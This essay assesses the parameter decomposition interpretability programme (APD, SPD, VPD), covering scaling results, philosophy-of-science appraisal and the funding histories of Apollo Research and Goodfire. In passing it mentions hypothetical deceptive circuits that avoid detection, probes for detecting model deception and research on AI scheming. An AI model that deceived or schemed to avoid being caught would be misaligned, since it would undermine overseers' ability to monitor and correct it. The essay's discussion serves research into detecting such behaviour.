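They suggest that the network may store these facts in its first MLP layer, but an experiment in their appendix shows that a successful edit does not establish where a fact is stored. When they deleted the entire later layer where the basketball fact was easiest to edit, the model still produced the fact. They could not repeat this check on the first layer because deleting it destroys the model.

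### Circuits that are always in use

A reader of the VPD announcement questioned whether the method looks for the right kind of circuit, since it searches for parts that matter on few tokens and the most important circuits to understand may matter on many. The reader's examples were a circuit for a deceptive character trying not to get caught and one for steering events towards a goal. These might rarely be active while a model learns to predict ordinary text, but they could be active much of the time if later training made the model dangerous by making it rely on them.

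Lucius Bushnaq replied by pointing to the pair that attends to recent tokens, and conceded the point described earlier about circuits in one layer that are all in use at every position. But he argued that when such circuits are sometimes idle, separating them lowers the training loss, and that the remaining difficulty is making the training good enough to find the separation.

A simple calculation supports both the reply and the worry behind the objection. Suppose a model uses each of two rank-one circuits on a fraction p of tokens, independently. A token then needs 2p subcomponents on average if VPD separates the circuits, and 2(1 − (1 − p)²) if VPD mixes them so that using either circuit requires both subcomponents.

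| Share of tokens on which each circuit is in use | Separate | Mixed | Saving from separating them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.040 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |

As Bushnaq said, separating the circuits always helps unless both are always in use. But the benefit shrinks as the circuits become more common, and training has to find it among many competing terms. Bushnaq did not know whether the current method could separate two very common circuits in practice. Building two such circuits into a small network would test this, and would be more informative than finding another single mechanism that is always on.

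### Larger models since May 2026

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced their VPD paper, they called parameter decomposition more or less ready to use at scale on models that people care about. In the paper itself, they were more cautious and expected larger models to reveal new problems.

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the abbreviations for numpy and pandas in a model about three times as large as the VPD paper's, not counting the vocabulary tables. In September, Cao and colleagues used their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), to decompose all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts.

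Cao and colleagues examined a circuit that other researchers had mapped in 2022. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once. ASPD found parts that matched the known roles of several attention heads, although its training had used no information about the circuit. One of these heads helps the model avoid repeating "John". When the researchers removed one query part and one key part from it, its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. This is a rare check against a mechanism established outside the programme, although the researchers knew which heads to examine and some similar parts remain only partly understood.

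Cao and colleagues also decomposed one matrix from each of two much larger models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, and ran VPD on the same matrices. They measured intruder detection, where chance is 0.2. They also removed the parts most closely tied to a chosen feature and measured how precisely this affected the feature relative to removing random parts, where a score of 1 is no better than random.

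| Test | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Intruder detection, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Precision of edits, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of edits, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On both larger models, VPD's parts scored at or barely above chance for interpretability, and its edits were no better than random. Some of this may be due to how the comparison was set up. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD usually needs retuning for each new model, particularly the penalty on importance and two learning rates, but Cao and colleagues used the same VPD settings on all three models. They also tried a version that adjusted the penalty automatically and trained on the matrix's own output. It scored only 0.25 and 0.24 on intruder detection for the larger models, so poor tuning of that penalty is unlikely to be the whole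 explanation. The editing test also favours ASPD, because the test's targets are defined with an activation dictionary and ASPD builds its parts around such a dictionary.

ASPD's better scores give little support to the programme's hard core. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the weights and that one can remove unneeded parts in any combination, because they found that these had mixed or harmful effects. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, and a transcoder they trained this way did about as well as ASPD on intruder detection for Qwen-3-8B. ASPD, which scaled to a model with eight billion parameters, is therefore closer to an activation dictionary than to VPD. To support the claim that VPD was ready for such models, someone still has to decompose one successfully with VPD, preferably after tuning it as carefully as its rivals.

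## New predictions or old problems restated

Someone could accept every measurement the researchers have published and still think that parameter decomposition only restates the troubles of activation dictionaries in a new vocabulary. Set out as an argument, the complaint is:

1. Researchers knew about the problems that parameter decomposition claims to solve before anyone developed it.
2. They built its losses to avoid those problems.
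3. If researchers build a method to produce a result, the result is an accommodation.
4. Success on those problems is therefore accommodation, and it does not make the programme progressive.

The claim about timing is correct. In the introduction to the first paper, Braun and colleagues list the faults of dictionaries described earlier, including their failure to settle on one set of basic units. But although dictionary researchers knew in January 2025 that larger dictionaries split features, nobody knew how many parts a decomposition of a particular transformer would use, or which of those parts would direct its attention to recent words.

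The claim about the losses is true of only some results. VPD's losses reward a decomposition for using few subcomponents on each input, for keeping the output accurate when the others are weakened, and for leaving little of the original weights unaccounted for. Finding these properties in a finished decomposition shows how well training went. But no term in the loss measures how many subcomponents are used across the whole dataset, which attention heads share a task, or what happens when someone rewrites a subcomponent.

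The argument is weakest where it infers that a result was merely accommodated because the method was designed to produce it. A theorist can adjust a theory until it entails the result she wants, but someone who trains a decomposition can adjust only the components, not the network, and the network may not have the property that the loss selects for.

### What a loss cannot guarantee

A loss can set requirements that no decomposition can meet. Suppose, for example, that a matrix returns any two-dimensional vector unchanged and that its inputs point in three different directions. We want to split the matrix into rank-one parts so that each input needs only one part, and removing any of the others makes no difference. The output of a rank-one part always lies along the same direction, so each input needs its own part. Each part must also contribute nothing on the other two inputs, so it must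 read from a direction at right angles to both, but no such direction exists in two dimensions. However long training runs, the decomposition will either give a wrong output or use two parts per input.

The same requirement would have been easy to meet with only two input directions. Whether a good fit is possible therefore depends on the network and its inputs, so finding one is a discovery about them. This is the best reply to the complaint, and it applies even to the properties that training rewards directly.

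The reply works only if some networks would fail the test. If the idle parts only have to be removable all at once, every network passes, because a lookup table counts as a decomposition of it, so we would learn nothing from a pass. The stricter condition excludes the lookup table, but the published decomposition of the language model also violates it under a strong adversary. The finding is therefore only that the model has parts that tolerate random weakening and mild attack, which is less than the theory requires.

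A heavier penalty on importance will always produce fewer active subcomponents but make the output less accurate, so the figure of 205 per position needs a control, like the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues used. One could run VPD on a network that probably has no separable mechanisms, such as the modular addition networks that Sharkey expects decomposition to leave whole. If VPD described those networks with equally few parts and equally small errors, the low count would reflect VPD rather than language models.

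### Sorting the results

The table below applies the three accounts of novelty to the main results. The last column shows whether a decomposition could have reached a low training loss without having the property. A "yes" in any column counts in the programme's favour.

| Result | Unknown beforehand? | Not used in building the method? | Not expected from dictionaries? | Could have failed despite a low loss? |
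|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few subcomponents per position | yes | no | no | no |
| Expected parts found in toy bottleneck networks | no | no | no | barely |
| A linear map stays in one piece | yes | partly | yes | barely |
| The number of live subcomponents stays level | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| One query-key pair directs several heads to recent tokens | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Rewriting one subcomponent changes emoticons | yes | yes | no | yes |
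| Changing one number destroys German | yes | yes | unclear | yes |

The temporal account draws few distinctions here, because nobody had decomposed this language model before and so every measurement on it was new. Most of the distinctions come from the other columns.

The hardest result to classify is that the number of subcomponents in use hardly changed when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available over an eightfold range. Splitting was an old problem, and avoiding it was one of the programme's aims. But the prediction came well before the test, in January 2025, when Braun and colleagues argued that requiring the components to add up to the network's weights would prevent splitting.

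The researchers also built part of the answer into the loss. Suppose a mechanism returns a two-dimensional vector unchanged, and training replaces it with eight rank-one subcomponents whose directions are 22.5 degrees apart. On an input along one of those directions, the matching subcomponent gives the right output by itself. The genuine mechanism would usually need two subcomponents on the same input, so the penalty on importance favours the eight. But all eight together return a vector four times too long, and the leftover Δ must subtract the excess. An adversary can keep all eight, remove Δ, and ruin the output. The removal condition therefore discourages this kind of splitting, although nothing in the loss fixes the total number of subcomponents.

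The explanation also changed in this example. The eight parts and their leftover add up exactly to the original matrix, so the argument from the sum does not rule them out. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues called the removal condition the "key reason" that VPD avoids splitting. They did not invent the condition to save the prediction. But the prediction came true for a different reason from the one first given for it, which makes it weaker evidence for the original argument.

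Subcomponents sometimes fall out of use early in training and never recover. Losing a fixed share of them this way would not explain why the final count stayed level, because a decomposition that started with eight times as many should then end with about eight times as many in use. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that the pattern held through extensive changes to the settings. A more serious gap in the evidence is that even the smallest run started with nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used. If the model needs about 7,000, a run that starts with 3,000 should reconstruct it noticeably worse, and one that starts with 10,000 should do about as well as the largest.

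The result does very well in the comparison with dictionaries. A supporter of transcoders would have expected a larger decomposition to use more parts, because larger transcoders trained on the same model use more parts as well.

The finding about attention depends less on the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues had already observed that several heads in one layer attend to the preceding token when they looked for subcomponents that might be responsible. They did predict that removing one query subcomponent would reduce this attention in all of those heads at once. They used the weights to derive the pair's effect at each distance, but they admit that they "cheat slightly" by taking one thing from the data, the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation. The signs determine whether the pair raises or lowers attention, and obtaining them does not involve the attention patterns they were trying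 to explain.

VPD does not require such a pair to act through many heads. The query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" has most of its weight in two of the layer's six heads and negligible weight in the others. Attention to recent tokens could have been confined in the same way, or each head could have had its own pair. The result would not have astonished a supporter of dictionaries, since other researchers had suggested by 2023 that heads share tasks, but activation-based methods had struggled to isolate the parts involved.

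The emoticon edit is different because it replaces a write direction, and training never rewards a decomposition for the effects of doing that. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they used the first interpretable editing technique they tried, rather than tuning one until it worked, although they did choose a favourable task. But dictionary researchers had been changing models' behaviour with single features since 2023, so their programme would also have led us to expect some such edit to work. If a novel fact has to be one that no rival programme also predicts, the edit favours neither programme.

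### What the first paper promised

The January 2025 paper discusses at length what the approach might achieve, so we can compare its confident claims and its mere hopes with the later record. "Untested" here means that the VPD paper reports no test.

| Promise or expectation in January 2025 | Status | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger decompositions will not split features | Confirmed on small models | The number in use stayed level |
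| The method needs no adaptation to different architectures | Confirmed within transformers, otherwise untested | One procedure handled attention and MLP matrices |
| Cheaper versions will make real models feasible | Confirmed for small language models | Rank-one parts made this possible; evidence on larger models is poor |
| Sensitivity to settings may fade in larger networks | Failed so far | VPD usually needs retuning for each new model |
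| Components will be minimal circuits | Reinterpreted | A circuit is now a graph of many subcomponents |
| The method will avoid the dictionaries' lack of canonical units | Reinterpreted | Separate runs differ, and the researchers no longer require uniqueness |
| Editing and unlearning may become easier | Confirmed in selected cases | LoRA did better on emoticons with enough data, but worse on German with little |
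| Mechanisms will supply a definition of a feature | Untested | The definition has not yet decided a disputed case |
| Mechanisms will explain feature geometry | Untested | No experiment |
| Monitoring for unusual mechanisms will become possible | Untested | No experiment |

What counts as a circuit has changed. In 2025 a component could extend over the whole network, and Braun and colleagues suggested that each could be regarded as a circuit. But a VPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues now explain one predicted word with a graph of roughly 150 subcomponents, using gradients to estimate how they influence one another. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the model's output from such a graph alone, so it does not fully explain the computation.

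Some of the original idea survives. Bushnaq and colleagues can group subcomponents into larger components. When they studied how the model closes the bracket in "<u, v>", they found one group for opening angle brackets with members in two attention layers, which is the kind of distributed part the first paper described. But they seldom use the grouping and have not tuned it carefully, so the broader idea remains mostly unexamined.

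Braun and colleagues criticised dictionaries for not finding canonical units and offered parameter decomposition as an alternative, which suggests that parameter decomposition should find them. The programme's researchers now accept that separate runs may produce different but equally good decompositions. Dictionary researchers could say the same about their own features, so the programme's researchers can no longer criticise dictionaries for this without qualification.

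The expectation about settings was the most cautious. Braun and colleagues had needed less tuning for their larger toy networks and thought interference might have made the smallest ones unusually difficult. The later need for retuning counts against this expectation, but not against the hard core.

Feature geometry offers a better opportunity for a new prediction than most of the promises researchers have tested. Braun and colleagues argue that features have similar directions because the network applies the same mechanisms to them. If so, features with similar directions should require many of the same subcomponents, and features with very different directions should share fewer. VPD's losses do not refer to dictionary features, so researchers could make this prediction for a published decomposition and then check it against a separately trained dictionary.

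### When a restatement is progress

The complaint assumes that restating an old problem is worth little. Lakatos's own early work on mathematics suggests otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his dialogue *Proofs and Refutations* reconstructs the history of a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2:

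```
cube:                                    8 - 12 +  6  =  2
picture frame:                          16 - 32 + 16  =  0
cube with a square hole through it:     16 - 24 + 10  =  2
```

The picture frame is a counterexample if it is a polyhedron. Mathematicians had never needed to decide whether it is, and their idea of a polyhedron was too vague to settle the matter. One response is to restrict the conjecture to solids without holes. This saves the conjecture but excludes too much, since the drilled cube has a hole and still satisfies the formula. At the extreme, one could define the relevant solids as those that satisfy the formula, but the conjecture would then be true and empty. A better response is to ask the more general question of how corners, edges and faces are related in any polyhedron. For solids whose faces have no holes, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 − 2h, where h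 is the number of tunnels. The picture frame has one tunnel, so its total is 0. Trying to save the conjecture led people to make the concept of a polyhedron precise.

The word "feature" has a similar problem. Braun and colleagues discuss three definitions that Elhage and colleagues considered. If a feature is any function of the input, "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". If it is a property that people can interpret, a network cannot have features for concepts that people lack. If it is a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network, the definition describes one network's features by reference to another network, and it may exclude multidimensional features. Braun and colleagues propose instead that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

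This gives researchers a way to answer some questions that the first definition gives them no way to test. To find out whether "cat or car" is a feature of a given network, one could look for machinery that the network uses to recognise both, remove it, and see whether recognition of cats and cars fails together. If one can remove the machinery for cats without affecting recognition of cars, the network has two features.

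The definition is only as good as its concept of a mechanism, which still depends on the method's own requirements. If "mechanism" meant only "whatever VPD returns", the claim that networks consist of mechanisms would be irrefutable but empty, like the claim that all polyhedra satisfy Euler's formula if "polyhedron" meant only "a solid that satisfies the formula". The definition avoids this because removal experiments can fail.

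Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science who followed Lakatos in judging long research traditions instead of single theories, would give the restatement more credit. As *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* summarises his view, science aims to solve empirical and conceptual problems, and we should judge theories by the number and importance of the problems they solve. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, says a theory solves an empirical problem if, given the starting conditions, it entails a description of the situation that poses the problem. We do not have to know whether the theory is true or the best solution available. He adds that in many periods scientists put no special emphasis on surprising predictions.

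Laudan and Lakatos would therefore judge the same record differently. Laudan would hardly care that researchers knew about feature splitting and designed a loss that discourages it. He would count the method as progress if it deals with an important problem that dictionaries leave open. He could also count a clearer definition of a feature as progress on a conceptual problem before anyone had made a prediction with it. Lakatos accepted a new scientific theory only if it led to the discovery of novel facts, so he would credit the definition only if it led to such discoveries in experiments like the one with cats and cars.

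Even by Laudan's standard, feature geometry is still unsolved, because nobody has derived from a decomposition that Einstein's direction should lie near those for physics. Laudan would also have to count the conceptual difficulties that parameter decomposition has introduced, such as how much robustness to demand and how to measure the simplicity of a part. The result depends on how one separates and weighs problems. Splitting, absorption and the lack of canonical units could count as three problems or as one, and Laudan concedes that his model still needs clear criteria for this.

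History also gives some reason not to rely too heavily on conceptual tidiness. *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993) points out that between 1840 and 1885 chemists preferred Justus Liebig's theory of acids to Antoine Lavoisier's, even though Liebig's had three major conceptual problems and Lavoisier's had only one. Lavoisier's theory could not explain why compounds such as hydrogen chloride are acids. A modern classification of acids has since revived the conceptual merits of his scheme, but chemists of the time had practical reasons to want a theory that covered the acids in their laboratories. Researchers who keep using dictionaries today may likewise be choosing a method that is useful for more of their work over one with a clearer account of what it finds.

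## Why small teams at Apollo Research and Goodfire made the bet

The researchers who started parameter decomposition had spent years working on sparse autoencoders, the method they hoped to replace. Sharkey worked at the AI company Conjecture before he helped to found Apollo Research in 2023. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he studied sparse autoencoders there as a solution to superposition. He co-authored Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 paper on dictionary features, and in 2024 he and Braun worked on end-to-end training. He told Filan that his team kept noticing conceptual problems with autoencoders, and eventually practical ones.

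Bushnaq had been looking for a theory on which to base the decomposition of networks, and Sharkey said the first paper brought their two lines of thought together. Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, a co-author of the paper, had worked out how one network could hold many small circuits in superposition. Their theory suggested that circuits can avoid interfering with one another only if each has low rank or occupies few layers. Braun and colleagues cited it as a reason to expect versions of their method that need less compute, and SPD later followed the same idea by using rank-one pieces.

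### What the team expected at the end of 2024

The best evidence of the teams' reasons is Apollo Research's *18-month update*, because it appeared in December 2024, a month before the first paper, when nobody knew how the work would turn out. The Apollo team had spent six months on a method it then called Sparse Parameter Decomposition. It was "cautiously optimistic" and had some encouraging results, all from toy networks. It had also looked for faults in its own theoretical assumptions, and the work on circuits in superposition grew out of those discussions. The update was partly an appeal for donations, so it probably presents the prospects favourably.

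Apollo pursued other interpretability work alongside parameter decomposition. One project tested whether simple probes on a model's activations could detect deception. Early results suggested that probes could be one layer of defence but were not reliable enough alone.

Braun and colleagues wanted to clear up confusions in the dictionary approach and to build a method that would work on real models. They admitted that APD was suitable only for toy models. They thought their principles might also be used to design networks that are easier to take apart, but left that for later.

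The researchers answered the worry about APD's compute requirements by arguing that dictionaries might require even more. Training a single dictionary takes little compute compared with training a network. But reverse engineering a whole network would take a dictionary for every layer and a way to connect them, without knowing in advance how large each should be. This was a fair reply to anyone who compared APD with one dictionary. It did not show that an efficient version of APD was possible, and the researchers had only theoretical reasons to expect one.

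### Five authors, then three, then eight

| Method | Announced | Authors | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | January 2025 | 5 | Apollo Research |
| SPD | June 2025 | 3 | Goodfire |
| VPD | May 2026 | 8 | four at Goodfire, three at MATS, one independent |

The second row overstates Goodfire's role. Bushnaq and colleagues note that Bushnaq and Braun did most of their work on SPD while still at Apollo. The increase to eight authors is also less than it seems, because three were fellows at MATS, a programme in which newcomers work with established alignment researchers. The independent author, Linda Linsefors, had a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

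Heimersheim, one of the first paper's three joint first authors, later joined the research organisation FAR.AI rather than Goodfire. As described earlier, he supervised the work that undermined one of APD's main toy results. The programme benefited from a former member who knew the method well and was willing to help test it.

The 2026 team also included Bart Bussmann from the rival programme, where he had led the work on Matryoshka dictionaries. He trained the transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues compared with VPD, and he analysed feature splitting. This makes it less likely that the transcoders did badly because the team didn't know how to train them.

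### Why Apollo stopped

Apollo ended its work on parameter decomposition in the first half of 2025, apparently not because the method had failed. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sharkey said he and his colleagues thought Apollo should "double down on the evals side of things", meaning tests of what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave. The decision left his team "a bit in the lurch", although he said everyone agreed it was right. He, Braun and Bushnaq then moved to Goodfire. They had announced APD from Apollo in late January, and they published SPD from Goodfire in late June.

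Apollo's later plans fit this account. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation and described work on evals, governance and tools for monitoring AI agents, but did not mention interpretability. By May, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its research centred on whether and how future systems will scheme, that is, covertly pursue their own aims. Neither announcement explains the 2025 decision, so we depend on Sharkey for the motive, and he was still involved with Apollo and spoke warmly of it.

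Money may also have played a part. In December 2024 Apollo Research was still seeking long-term commitments of at least a million dollars a year, and particularly wanted a large funder for interpretability. Its leaders complained that fundraising took time away from technical work. Sharkey did not say whether such a funder came forward, but he agreed completely when his interviewer suggested that Goodfire's access to private capital could be a big advantage in scaling up the work.

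### What Goodfire offered

Sharkey had earlier introduced two of Goodfire's founders, Eric Ho and Tom McGrath, to each other. The company raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic among the others. In 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. It described two commercial uses of interpretability, shaping how models behave and extracting scientific knowledge from them, and promised to keep funding basic research.

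Goodfire's business did not depend on parameter decomposition. In January 2025 it had released sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models, and its April announcement listed autoencoders among its researchers' achievements. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Ho, describes autoencoders as a breakthrough in dealing with superposition. The company continued to study them afterwards, and within three weeks of announcing VPD in May 2026 it published research on whether they can capture the geometry of a network's representations.

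Investors in Goodfire were therefore betting on interpretability in general, so the company's valuation is weak evidence of what they thought of this method. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire is also weak evidence of what OpenAI thought of the method. In November 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company. But according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who is not an author of any of the three parameter decomposition papers.

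### Incentives to report failures

A company that sells interpretability has a reason to publicise what works. Donors can create similar pressure, as Apollo's update shows, but investors who expect a return have more to lose from a bad result. Did the move make the researchers less candid?

The researchers' papers do not suggest that the bet led them to hide their methods' faults. At Apollo, they wrote that APD suited only toy models. At Goodfire, Bushnaq and colleagues called APD "impractical" in the first lines of the SPD paper, and the VPD paper admits to "several pathologies that we missed" in SPD. These admissions were easy to make, however, because each came with a replacement that fixed the fault. Faults in the method they now promote are a better test of their candour, and the VPD paper reports several, including the damage done by strong adversaries, the poor match between separate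 runs and the cases where LoRA edited the model better.

The announcement of VPD, which described the method as nearly ready for larger models, was less careful than the paper. A more serious concern is that if Goodfire tried VPD on a large model and the method failed, the company would have no obligation to publish the result. But Goodfire did release the code, so others can test the method themselves, and the poor scores on larger models came from Cao and colleagues, none of whom worked on the VPD paper.

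Goodfire's newest arrangement could make this concern more pressing. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire and Apollo among four outside groups that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The terms he quotes do not mention parameter decomposition, but if Goodfire used it there and it did not help, the public might never find out.

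### Tolerance without a time limit

Lakatos thought scientists should shelter a young research programme from stronger rivals for a while. A new programme nearly always has less to show than an established one, so it would lose an immediate comparison and nobody would discover what it could become. Parameter decomposition needed this shelter in January 2025, because APD worked only on toy networks, while researchers had already trained dictionaries on models as large as GPT-4.

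But one could show the same leniency to any new idea, including a bad one. Feyerabend objected that Lakatos had set no time limit. If a programme that is degenerating today may recover later, its supporters can always justify another year of work. Lakatos's criteria could then be used to describe programmes but not to forbid anyone from pursuing one, and he would have accepted Feyerabend's own slogan, "anything goes", without admitting it.

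Lakatos replied in 1971 that appraising a programme is separate from advising people what to do. He conceded that someone may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, just as one may rationally play a risky game, provided that they do not deceive themselves about the risk, but he held that they may not deny the programme's poor record, which everyone should be able to see. He added that other people do not have to support them. Journal editors can reject papers that merely restate a position or explain failures away, and foundations can refuse to fund the research.

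This reply limits researchers somewhat, but it is weaker than it looks. If supporters of a degenerating programme may be right to continue, a funder who refuses them could be making a mistake. A foundation that followed Lakatos's advice in 1886 would have refused money to Prout's followers, whose central idea turned out to be nearly correct. One could answer that the money would still have been wasted, since physicists working on something else found the solution. Funders need a rule that does well on average, and such a rule can be sensible even if it sometimes cuts off a programme that was right.

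Of the points in the reply, the demand for an honest public record applies most directly here. The researchers have reported their measurements fairly well but their retreats less well. An honest record would list their change of position on canonical units as a withdrawn promise. It would also help if they said in advance what would count as failure. Mayner did this for one question about grouping subcomponents, but the three main papers set no such conditions for the programme as a whole.

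The researchers could also answer Feyerabend by setting their own limit. Philosophers can't say in general how many years a programme deserves, but researchers who expect their method to work on larger models can name a model size, a test and a date. Bushnaq and colleagues' statement about readiness comes close to such a forecast, but it doesn't specify a size, test or date.

In early 2025, Lakatos's advice gave funders little help in deciding whether to pay for parameter decomposition. Later work on dictionaries had already given disappointing results on the claim that they recover a network's own features, which was a reason to stop giving them nearly all the money. But parameter decomposition had no record to judge. The move to Goodfire partly avoided the question, since investors who wanted an interpretability company ended up paying for a research project they might not have chosen to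 fund on its own. Most of that money would probably not have gone to safety charities otherwise, but the programme did use some resources that other safety projects wanted, including three MATS fellows and a philanthropic grant.

### Dividing a field's labour

A method can be worth pursuing even if it will probably fail. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that what looks best to each scientist can be bad for the scientific community. If everyone joins the most promising programme, the last few to join add almost nothing and would do more good by trying something else.

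Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that 100 researchers working on dictionaries have a 50% chance of producing a method that does the job, and that 95 have a 49% chance. The other five could work on a rival with a 10% chance. Each of them would prefer the programme with better odds. But if the two programmes succeed or fail independently, dividing the group gives the field a better chance that at least one will work:

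```
100 on dictionaries:                   50%
95 and 5, independent:    1 - 0.51 × 0.90   = 54%
```

These two programmes are not independent, however. Both assume that a network uses only a few of its parts at a time. Suppose there is a 60% chance that this is true, and that neither programme can succeed if it is false. To keep the overall odds at 49% and 10%, dictionaries must then have an 82% chance of success when the assumption is true, and the rival a 17% chance:

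```
95 and 5, shared premise:    0.60 × (1 - 0.18 × 0.83)   = 51%
```

The benefit falls from about four percentage points to about one. A small rival is therefore worth most when it could succeed where the large programme fails. Parameter decomposition could do so if dictionaries fail because they imitate a network's computation instead of dividing up its weights, but not if networks don't work through small numbers of parts at all.

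Apollo Research made a similar argument in December 2024. It observed that most interpretability research followed directions that the leading AI companies were also pursuing, and thought that some organisation outside those companies should develop and criticise methods more independently. It wanted to be that organisation. Instead, the work moved to a company that had Anthropic as an investor and, by late 2026, was working inside OpenAI. The researchers kept their approach, so the field still has a rival method. But Apollo also wanted independence in who pays the researchers and who sees their results first, and the programme now has less of that.

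### The case for methods that already work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team would spend the effort differently, having given up on fully reverse engineering models after disappointing results with dictionaries. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks more researchers to choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and to measure progress on practical tasks. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* adds that this has become easier, because researchers can now study many of the relevant problems in existing models and "don't need to blindly fumble in the dark".

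Neel Nanda, who leads the team, discussed this change in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. On this more modest view, a method that finds most of a model's concepts most of the time could still be valuable alongside other safety techniques, even if it doesn't give a complete account of the computation.

Others doubt that a complete account is possible. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers want a description of an enormous model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these demands may conflict. The VPD results give this objection some support, since even the account of a single predicted word was too large for the researchers to explain in full.

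These are good reasons not to move most safety researchers to parameter decomposition, but they count less against a team of three to eight. Google DeepMind's appeal is about what additional researchers should do, so it allows a few people to keep pursuing the ambitious goal. There was also no alternative that clearly worked in early 2025. Apollo's own probes for deception, among the most practical uses of interpretability, were not yet reliable enough to use alone. And the people making the bet had an unusual combination of experience with dictionaries and a theory of how circuits share a network, which would have been less useful in most other safety projects.

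The original bet seems rational, even though the researchers had only toy results, some of which later proved misleading. It was small, it addressed real faults in the leading method, and the same organisation was trying something more practical at the same time. Google DeepMind's demand for practical feedback is harder to set aside now that the programme has a method that runs on language models. The programme's researchers have yet to report a test of monitoring, or to compare their edits with the steering methods that dictionary researchers use.
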